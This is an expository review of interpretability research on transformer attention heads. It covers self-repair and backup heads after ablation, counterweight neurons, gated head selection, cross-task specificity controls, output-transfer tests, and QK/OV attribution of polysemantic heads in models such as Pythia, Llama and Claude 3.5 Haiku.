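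Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors spare capacity. They also tested whether their 26-head circuit, which includes the backups, responds to removals as the whole model does. It did for most sets of heads. But a search for the worst sets found some where the circuit's logit difference and the model's were up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original value of 3.56, so heads outside the circuit can evidently compensate too.

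*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured again, on its own prompts, how backup heads take over from the name movers. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other components probably reacted in turn.

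The method that gives the paper its name finds backups without testing every pair. It measures the effect of removing each candidate head, both in the intact model and with the name movers already removed, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. This takes 284 evaluations for 141 candidates. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

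The paper also proves that the intact model may not contain the information needed to tell a backup head from a head that does nothing. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same output, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing, so no score computed from these can separate them.

However, the researcher has to know the primary heads first, so the method suits preemption better than overdetermination. It also works less well outside IOI. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with independently measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

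### Self-repair on ordinary text

IOI prompts are short and artificial, so Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary training text. They used three sizes of GPT-2, three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. In most of these models, they resample-ablated individual heads across a million tokens. They then averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, so that tokens where the head had little effect would not dilute the result.

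Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family, while removing a head in the early layers more often disrupted later computation. The repair was usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage, because calculating one requires dividing by a head's direct effect, which produces extreme values when that effect is small. They say that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, holds.

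The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the prediction improved without the head. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Pythia-410M that had substantial direct effects, the change in logits showed no clear correlation with those effects. Someone who only ablated that head would learn very little about when it contributes.

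Part of the repair comes from a step that contains no head or neuron. Before computing logits, the model applies layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later components to react to it, the change in the logit is

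$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit}_{\text{intact}} + \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{DE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}_{\text{intact}})$$

In an invented example, the logit is 12, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.24 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the direct effect.

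In one head of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this average as rough, and had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100% to make it usable. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

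Another part of the compensation comes from neurons in later MLP layers that partly cancel the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that reads its output subtracts 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. In Llama-7B, they examined a head whose output is read by a layer of 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the selected tokens, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensated varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

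Later attention heads also contribute to the repair, and their share appears to depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI and measured how much of the repair came from each source. Removing ten such heads in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 of this. They normally attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit, and they did this less once the signal weakened. Other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and normalisation accounts for the small remainder.

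Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models after removing 0.5 logits of direct effect from each. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. Copy suppression was about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so there was much less suppression to release. If this holds for other tasks, ablation will understate heads' effects less in large models than in the small ones where researchers discovered self-repair. The evidence so far comes from IOI, where Gupta and colleagues report the same trend in a second model family, OPT. Repair also shrank with model size when they pruned heads across the model, or kept the retrieval heads but stored those heads' weights at lower precision.

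### Does a backup switch on, or does opposition stop?

In anti-erasure, a neuron that was already counteracting the head stops doing so when the head is removed. "Backup" is a misleading name for such a neuron, because the word suggests a component that becomes active only when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent self-repair is anti-erasure.

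They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons in steps, with a dose $\lambda$ of 1 for the normal value, 0 for a neutral value and −1 for the value that goes with the opposite verdict. At each step they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict:

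$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The first term is what the component contributes regardless of those neurons, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is its response to them. Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses were roughly straight lines. A component that responded only to a failure would instead stay flat as the signal weakened and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They call the 52 components with negative slopes *counterweights*, because these components oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it fades. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

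Whether ablation or the direct effect is the better measure depends on how other heads compensate. If a head adds 1 logit and a counterweight subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's net contribution in the intact model is 0.3, which ablation measures correctly and the direct effect overstates. If a backup writes nothing until the head is removed, the head supplied the whole logit, and ablation understates its contribution. The IOI backups seem to lie between these cases, because they were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers.

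There is still little evidence that counterweights are a general explanation. The evidence comes mainly from one task and one answer position, and Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose outputs visibly favour words for true or false. Three of the ten IOI heads did not fit the explanation. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda do, but changing a neuron's signal to the opposite verdict does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas removing a head does.

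### A layer that mattered on one prompt and not the other

In a 2026 forum post, a data scientist described an experiment in which redundancy depended on the prompt. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat had to name the item in a list that was missing from a count. The "clean" prompt lists Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango and then counts off "1 Peach 1 Orange 1 Grape and 1", so the answer is Mango. In the "corrupted" prompt, Mango replaces Orange in the count, so the answer is Orange. Mango's logit minus Orange's was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one.

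He then zeroed all 16 attention heads in layer 12. On the clean prompt, the model kept 92.6% of its preference for Mango. On the corrupted prompt, the logit difference went to 0.08, so the preference for Orange disappeared. Yet when he copied the layer's attention output at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run, the difference moved 79.9% of the way to its clean value, reaching about 5.3, enough to make the model prefer Mango.

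The results are compatible because patching and ablation test different things. Patching tests whether the layer's output can change the answer while the rest of the model processes the other prompt. Ablation on the clean run tests whether the model can still answer without that output. In the two-head example above, each head can restore the answer by itself, and the model can still answer when only one of them is removed.

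Patching one head at a time can miss heads that work only together. In layer 12, two heads each recovered 17.2% of the difference when patched separately, but together they recovered 74.8%.

The corrupted prompt has its own correct answer, Orange, and the intact model gave it. The data scientist concluded that layer 12 was the only path still carrying the correct signal on that prompt, but a simpler explanation is that the model can also follow the order of the original list, where Mango comes after Grape. This shortcut gives the right answer on the clean prompt and the wrong one on the corrupted prompt, where layer 12 would have to override it. The experiment covers only one pair of prompts, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Prompts in which the missing fruit is not last on the list would be a good test.

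### Learning gates for all heads together

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, look for a whole set of heads at once. They multiply the output of each head $h$ by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head alone and 0 removes it. They freeze the model and adjust all the gates by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

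The first term is the model's loss on the right answers. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}(g_h)$ rises as a gate opens, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates gently towards 1 and a negative one pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continue from there twice, once with a positive $\lambda$ and once with a negative one. Each gate's two final values determine its head's label.

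| Label | Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed closed |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high |
| Interfering | low | low |
| Irrelevant | high | low |

Fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, and it doesn't require matched pairs of prompts. In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, closing the gates of heads labelled facilitating lowered the probability of the right answer. Closing the gates of heads labelled interfering raised it, and closing those of heads labelled irrelevant made little difference.

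If two heads are interchangeable, pushing the gates closed should shut one and leave the other open. One run would then label one head facilitating and the other irrelevant, and another run might swap the labels. Something like this seems to happen in practice. On syntax questions, 68–73% of heads counted as facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but at most 1.5% did in all ten. On mathematics, 18–38% did in all ten. Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain several sets of heads that are each enough for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The fitting process could also cause some of the variation, since the share labelled at least once can only grow with more runs.

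Repeated runs therefore reveal redundancy that single ablations miss. But the gates minimise loss over a whole dataset, so a head that rarely fires can still look irrelevant. Closing a gate also replaces the head's output with zero, which has the problems described earlier. The labels also don't show what a head computes or which other head can replace it.

Measuring direct effects avoids some of these limits. It works on a single prompt and needs only the intact run, so it would detect the name movers' contribution even though removing them barely changes the model's output. However, it would miss both heads in the two-head example, because they affect the logits only through a later layer. To study such heads, a researcher has to insert their outputs into another run or remove several heads together.

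## Does damage from ablation show what a head computes?

An ablation can show that a model needs a head for a task. The damage alone does not establish that the head performs part of the task, though researchers often draw that conclusion. Suppose removing a head ruins a model's answers to questions such as "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" The head might add the hours. But it might also do basic processing that later layers need for almost any text, or do something that many tasks rely on, such as passing information about each token to the next position. Or the model might need the head's output to keep track of the prompt, even though that output contains no signal for later layers to add. An ordinary ablation could show the same fall in accuracy in all four cases.

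### Damage that other heads would also cause

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports a case in which general disruption probably explains most of the damage. The small model OLMo 1B correctly continued 80.5% of sequences such as the days of the week. Xu picked the five heads that attended most strongly from the last item to itself, a pattern associated with the successor heads that Gould and colleagues studied. Replacing these heads' outputs with the mean reduced accuracy to zero.

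All five heads were in the first layer, though. Removing five other heads from that layer lowered accuracy by an average of 57.5 points over ten random draws, with a standard deviation of 18.1 points. Removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy more, but we would expect most of that loss from removing almost any five heads in the layer.

Comparing a head with random heads from the same layer makes general disruption a less likely explanation for the damage. But the head may still do something that many tasks need and that the random heads don't do. Ruling that out requires testing other tasks, as Huang did when she compared copying with sums.

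### Removing another task's circuit

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani made a broader comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They tested five models, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP block affected the right answer, and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept on at least half of its prompts.

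They then set a whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, the *specificity gap* for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means removing the other tasks' circuits hurts task $A$ about as much as removing its own. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with single MLP neurons instead of whole components. They also estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to avoid a separate run for every component.

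| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Median share of one prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Li and Subramani found that, on most tasks, removing the task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing a random set with the same size and mix of components, so these circuits would have passed an ordinary test of importance. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The gaps between the two stayed small (1.6 and 6.9 points) when they replaced outputs with means instead of zeros.

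The neuron circuits were much more specific, except on IOI, where removing the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged. But the circuits contained so few of the neurons that mattered on any one prompt that they hardly describe the task as a whole.

The component result is more about MLP blocks than attention heads. MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, the EAP-IG circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. Seventeen components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits for Llama-3.2-3B, but only three were heads. One was an attention sink, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task, as we would expect of heads that do the same job for many tasks.

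*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* tests only attention heads, on eight tasks of extracting facts from US company filings. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing the retrieval heads that ranked highest for one task broadly damaged performance on the other tasks. A shared retrieval mechanism is a natural explanation, since all eight tasks require finding a fact in a document. Another is that some tasks may be easier to break than others, because the tasks that collapsed were partly the same from model to model.

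A component that several tasks share can do different things for each. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use different ones. A head can attend to different tokens and copy different content depending on the prompt. Ablating a component removes all of its functions at once, so a small specificity gap does not show that the component has a single general role.

### Attending to the right word without being needed

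Researchers often choose candidate heads by their attention patterns and then ablate them. Xu did this for four tasks in three models: OLMo 1B, Pythia 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The tasks were IOI, the sequences, completing a range of years ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17") and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

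For IOI, Xu selected heads using four patterns from the circuit Wang and colleagues described. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, after removing each set of heads.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five heads that favour the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
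| Five heads that favour the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different kind of head mattered most in each model. The head with the sharpest preference for the right name is in Pythia 1B. It gives that name about 20 times as much attention as the other name. Yet removing that head and the four ranked below it raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with an average rise of 2.7 points from removing random heads in the same layers.

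Xu calls these five heads correlates, meaning that they attend to the name after earlier layers have worked out the answer. That label may be too strong. Removing the five heads that favour the repeated name lowered accuracy by 33 points, while removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the model favour the wrong name. So the heads that favour the right name seem to contribute, and other heads can compensate when they are removed.

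Accuracy also didn't reveal an effect in OLMoE. Removing the heads that favour the repeated name cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy barely changed because the right name still came first.

The year task shows that heads that behave quite differently elsewhere can attend to the same tokens on one kind of prompt. In Pythia 1B, removing the five heads that attended most to the last two digits of the starting year lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers had no effect. On a separate set of test patterns, one of these five heads behaves as a typical induction head and another attends mainly to the first token. Their attention to the starting year therefore describes only what they do on this template.

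Xu reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same leading kind of head with a comparable effect. That depends on what counts as comparable, since previous-token heads had the largest effect in five of the twelve, including the city task in both OLMo (−32 points) and OLMoE (−38). The results do support the weaker conclusion that researchers can't assume a kind of head is equally important in a new model and in the one where it was first described.

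### Sinks near the top of the list

A typical prompt in the city task would be "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Pythia 1B gave the right city 49.0% of the time. When Xu removed the five heads that best fitted the expected pattern of attending to the right city, accuracy rose to 86.4%. Removing any one of the five alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 percentage points.

Four of these heads attend mainly to the first token and less to the cities. Xu argues that what they write from the first token interferes with recalling the city, and calls them interferers, a label similar to the one Nam and colleagues give heads whose removal helps. But the five heads gave the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one, so they may instead have done harm by copying both cities. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

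Excluding sink heads, which attend mainly to the first token, seemed to solve the problem in Pythia but not in OLMo 1B. In Pythia, removing the five highest-ranked heads that remained, one of them from the original five, lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. In OLMo 1B, 78% of all heads are sink heads, including all five top candidates. Removing three of the five individually lowered accuracy by 6 to 17 points, removing another raised it by 13, and removing the last made almost no difference. Xu's filter excluded all five, including the ones that mattered, and removing the remaining candidates lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

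Sinks also turned up in a different kind of test. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how small Pythia models suddenly acquire abilities such as copying a sequence. They took the last saved checkpoint before a model first got a prompt right and forced one head at a time to use its attention pattern from the next checkpoint. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They call this a causal ablation, although it inserts a newly learned pattern instead of removing the head.

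Many of the highest-ranked heads, especially in early checkpoints, behaved like attention sinks. Baherwani and colleagues discarded every head whose attention to the first token rose at all positions between the two checkpoints, then kept the top 16 of the rest. Checking whether the first token already received the most attention was not enough, because some heads were still becoming sinks.

The filter makes sense for finding heads that move information relevant to the task, and some of the remaining heads had recognisable patterns, such as attending to the previous token. But the discarded heads had raised the probability of the right answer too. A head that turns into a sink often writes less, so the model may have improved partly because these heads stopped adding irrelevant content. The final list omits these heads, so it doesn't account for that part of the improvement.

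### Moving a head's output into another prompt

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether heads that look responsible for an operation can carry it into a new prompt. He used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and five families of 25 prompts each: arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times. He began with three checks that researchers commonly combine.

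1. *Necessary:* setting the head's output to zero lowers the log-probability of the right answer more in one family than in any other.
2. *Decodable:* a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which family or operation the prompt involves.
3. *Restorable:* after the ablation, putting the head's normal output back on the same prompt repairs the damage.

The last two checks add less evidence than they seem to. Classifiers identified the family from the selected heads with 76–93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. Putting a head's output back at every token necessarily repairs all the damage, because it recreates the intact model. Restoration is informative only when it is partial, so Quirke restored the output only at the prompt's tokens or only at the answer's.

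In Qwen, removing the five heads selected for clock times caused 1.875 nats of damage on that family of prompts and at most 0.486 on any other. Restoring the leading head's output at prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6% at answer tokens, so the head mattered mostly while the model was processing the question.

Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. For example, the source prompt might be "3 hours after 2:00" and the target "3 hours before 2:00". If the output carried an instruction to add, the model's answer should shift from 11:00 towards 5:00. The log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. Unrelated and even impossible answers also became more likely. The head's output carried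 general information about the source prompt, not a specific instruction to add.

Another control uses two prompts with different operations but the same answer. If copying the output between them changes the scores by a similar amount, Quirke concludes that the output carries information about the answer or the prompt in general. On Mistral's comparison questions, the main transfer lowered the share of prompts where the right answer ranked first from 73.0% to 64.5%, and the same-answer control lowered it from 72.5% to 60.0%. This control is harder to interpret than the same-operation one, because a real switch of operation could also change the target's answer.

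Quirke ran the transfer test with its full set of controls on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family. No head or group of heads transferred its operation cleanly. He lists eight cases, six single heads and two groups of five heads, in which restoration at prompt tokens had repaired at least 70% of the damage. In three of them, the scores moved, but only about as much as in the controls. In the other five, the source's answer hardly changed or became less likely.

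A head in Qwen seemed specific to arithmetic, and its output mattered almost entirely at answer tokens. But when Quirke scored complete answers instead of log-probabilities, removing the head broke 9.2% of 120 arithmetic prompts and up to 10.0% of prompts in the comparison families, mostly clock times. The head probably helps the model produce several kinds of answers.

### How much does a failed transfer prove?

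A failed transfer is informative only if the test can detect a successful one. Quirke inserted a known function vector into Qwen prompts that did not state the task, and the success rate rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector never changed the answer. He also trained three tiny models to add and subtract. In one, he found a compact internal state for the operation, and moving it switched the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control.

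The main experiment tried to move an attention head's output against an explicit instruction in a full-size model. Neither test did this, so Quirke doesn't claim that heads never carry a portable operation. The first version of his paper had a different title and a stronger claim, so accounts based on it may overstate the result. The prompts also followed fixed templates, and the head-transfer results lack complete uncertainty estimates.

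Yang and colleagues did find heads that carry abstract information between prompts, but those heads mark roles in a pattern. Quirke was looking for a choice between operations such as adding and subtracting.

A head can also do part of a calculation without encoding which operation to perform. For example, a name mover copies whichever name the earlier heads direct it to. Moving its output to another sentence would transfer a name, not the rule for choosing one, so the head would fail this kind of test even though it contributes to the circuit's calculation.

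### Which claim does each control support?

The additional controls require more computation, but they are still practical for models of this size. On one Nvidia A100 processor, Quirke's ablation screen took two to three hours per model, and a transfer test took one to two hours for each combination of model and family. The table shows what a researcher could say about a head or group that passes each control.

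| Added control | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Remove random heads from the same layers | The task depends on these heads more than on comparable ones |
| Measure other tasks that the model does well | The damage is largely specific to this task |
| Remove the heads that matter most to other tasks | The task needs these heads in particular, not just any important heads |
| Remove each head in the group separately | These members of the group help, and these get in the way |
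| Restore the output only at prompt tokens or only at answer tokens | The model needs the head mainly while reading, or mainly while answering |
| Move the output into a prompt for another operation, with same-operation and same-answer controls | The head's output can tell the model which operation to perform |

Even a successful transfer would not show that a head performs the operation. The head's output could make the model add by indicating that addition is needed, while later layers compute the sum.

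## What does reading one head across many prompts reveal?

Every control in that table starts from a task the researcher has already chosen. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual routine, in which researchers pick a task, find the heads that matter to it, often by ablation, and name them after the task. A head may have other roles that the name hides, and Kadem and Zheng point out that ablation disrupts all of them at once. Multiprompt dynamic analysis instead starts from the head and looks for whatever it does in ordinary text.

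### From a score to a guess

Luger and colleagues demonstrated this with HeadVis on four heads of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. HeadVis opens with a scatter plot of the heads, and the user chooses the axes from a list of scores. One of these, the *induction score*, measures prefix matching as Olsson and colleagues did, but on ordinary text instead of random tokens.

A score detects only the behavior it measures, so the induction score misses a looser kind of induction that some heads in the middle layers perform. In this kind, the current token only has to resemble an earlier one. These heads match antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or words across languages.

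In the texts that the user then reads, HeadVis colours each token by the largest attention weight that token gives to any earlier token, and hovering over a token shows where its attention goes. The code that Luger and colleagues released excludes the first token when it finds these maxima, so the most common attention sink doesn't fill the list.

One induction head's strongest attention in a poem was from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. This suggests that the head matches rhymes, but the attention pattern alone cannot show what it matched. Luger and colleagues used QK and OV attribution to find out.

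### QK and OV attribution

QK attribution explains the raw score that a head computes for a pair of tokens, before the softmax turns scores into weights. It needs a sparse autoencoder or a similar network that describes the residual stream at each position as a sum of features:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is how active it is at position $i$, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the features miss. Substituting this into the score gives

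$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{a}\sum_{c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the current token (the query side) with a feature at the attended token (the key side). The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the feature labels of the largest ones. Kamath and colleagues describe the method in detail and note two complications. If the model normalises the residual stream before the attention layer, the calculation has to use a linear approximation of that step. Many models also add information about word order when they compute queries and keys, so part of the score doesn't come from features.

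For "gleam", the largest pair was a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. A literal induction head would pair "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X", and this head does the same with a sound instead of a token.

One pair can determine where a head attends. As an invented example, suppose the rhyme pair adds 6 to the scaled score for the line break after "dream", and a general tendency to attend to line breaks adds 1. Another line break, after a word that doesn't rhyme, scores 1, and the other 98 tokens score 0. The line break after "dream" then gets 92% of the attention, compared with under 3% without the rhyme pair.

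OV attribution does the same for what the head writes. To measure how much a head contributes to the link between feature $c$ at the attended token and feature $e$ at the current token, one layer later, Kamath and colleagues compute

$$f_c(j)\, f_e(i)\; A_{ij}\; d_e^\top W_O W_V\, d_c$$

The largest OV term for "gleam" linked "the current token is a line break" to "predict a line break", as in a literal induction head. So this head is unusual only in what determines where it attends.

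### What attribution graphs left out

Kamath and colleagues introduced QK attribution in 2025 to fill a gap in *attribution graphs*, which trace how features influence one another and the final prediction on a single prompt. Earlier graphs treated attention patterns as fixed to keep those influences linear, so they could show what a head moved between tokens but not why it attended where it did.

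Haiku predicts "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The earlier graph contained a strong link from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which shows little more than that the model copied the name. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called the formation of attention patterns the core remaining problem in *Progress on Attention*. Their example was a multiple-choice question, where all the interesting logic is in which answer the model attends to.

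QK attribution showed that the heads that copied "Sally" were matching both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from those heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this result. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' attention patterns, probably because later heads otherwise compensate, as in self-repair.

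In another case, Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Much the same features at "banana" fed both answers, and the important difference was which heads linked them to the colour. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted, and another set did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries flipped the answer to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

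Each of these graphs still explains only one prompt, and the next section covers whether the explanation carries over to others. Kamath and colleagues say they named each head for its role on the prompt they studied, and that they don't expect this to be its only role.

### One head with three unrelated behaviours

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. One of the heads involved, in an early layer, attends from each line break to the previous one and, together with heads that count characters, computes the line's width.

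Luger and colleagues read this head's firings on ordinary text and found two more behaviours. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also attends between parts of long words, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The three behaviours covered most of the examples they saw.

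The three behaviours might really be one, because tokens that look different to a reader could still produce similar vectors inside the head. To check, Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to run principal component analysis, which projects the vectors onto their main axes of variation. The behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. This only hints that the behaviours are distinct, because vectors can differ in directions that don't affect the attention score. A stronger test would be to build three heads, each with one behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original head.

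Researchers call a head with several unrelated roles *polysemantic*. A head can take on several roles more easily than a neuron can, because it can write information about years, word fragments and line widths in different directions, which later layers can read separately. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers can distinguish its meanings only by also reading other neurons.

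Luger and colleagues report no ablations of the heads they studied, so we can only infer what ablation would have found. Removing this head on fixed-width text would probably have made line breaks worse, and a researcher would have named it after line width. A researcher using a set of historical dates might have called the same head a "year head". Checking a few other tasks would have corrected either name only if one of those tasks needed another of the three behaviours. Averaging the damage over ordinary text would have mixed all three behaviours and hidden the rarer ones.

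The line-breaking study also shows how reading a head on wider data can produce a testable prediction. It found that heads which normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend to "@@" instead. That string is a separator in git diffs, which list changes to code, so a line count might sensibly start from it. If so, "@@" should disrupt the count in ordinary prose. The researchers inserted it into a prose passage without changing the line length. The heads attended to it, and the model, which had given the line break a probability of 0.79, no longer predicted it reliably.

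*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* then tests 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that did serious damage were mostly separators or strings from code. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to do more damage. This doesn't prove that the damage runs through those heads, because the inserted text can affect every part of the model, but it fits that explanation well. The paper doesn't specify whether the line-width head was one of the counting heads measured.

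### A head named after one of its uses

Another of the four heads came from Kamath and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions. They had found heads that attend to the correct option because a "correct answer" feature at that option matches a feature for being about to answer. The OV circuit then copies the option's label.

Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text. None of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question, which is not surprising because such questions are a small part of the text. But the examples gave only a vague idea of what the head did, and principal component analysis produced one continuous cloud with no clusters.

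Attributions were more useful. In each example they examined, the head copied content from a token the model had marked as relevant, when the model was about to produce matching content. This happened in multiple-choice questions, a sentiment-classification prompt and a dialogue between two speakers. The active features differed each time, so the head could have one general role or many narrow ones that follow the same template.

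To help decide, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that landed nearby. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in a wider range of contexts. These features are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the head brings them together. When the team repeated the test on the year behaviour of the line-width head, all the nearest features were about years.

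Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, general role, but they checked only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test against the rest.

Ablating the head might well have reduced accuracy a lot on multiple-choice questions and only a little on a control task such as addition. The researcher would then have had good evidence for a name that is too narrow, and the control would have made the mistake more convincing.

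### A head that attends to the odd one out

The last head, in a middle layer, attended mostly to and from place names, along with some people and sports teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This counts against the obvious guess that the head links teams to their players.

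Luger and colleagues tested the head on new sentences. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences, each claiming that five named cities are in the same country when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. By chance, this would happen in about 20%.

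The head's weights show the same pattern. Luger and colleagues compared each country's query with the keys of different cities by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The average was −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. Before the head applies its matrices, the residual stream vectors for a country and its own cities had an average similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign. Luger and colleagues call this *same-set suppression*.

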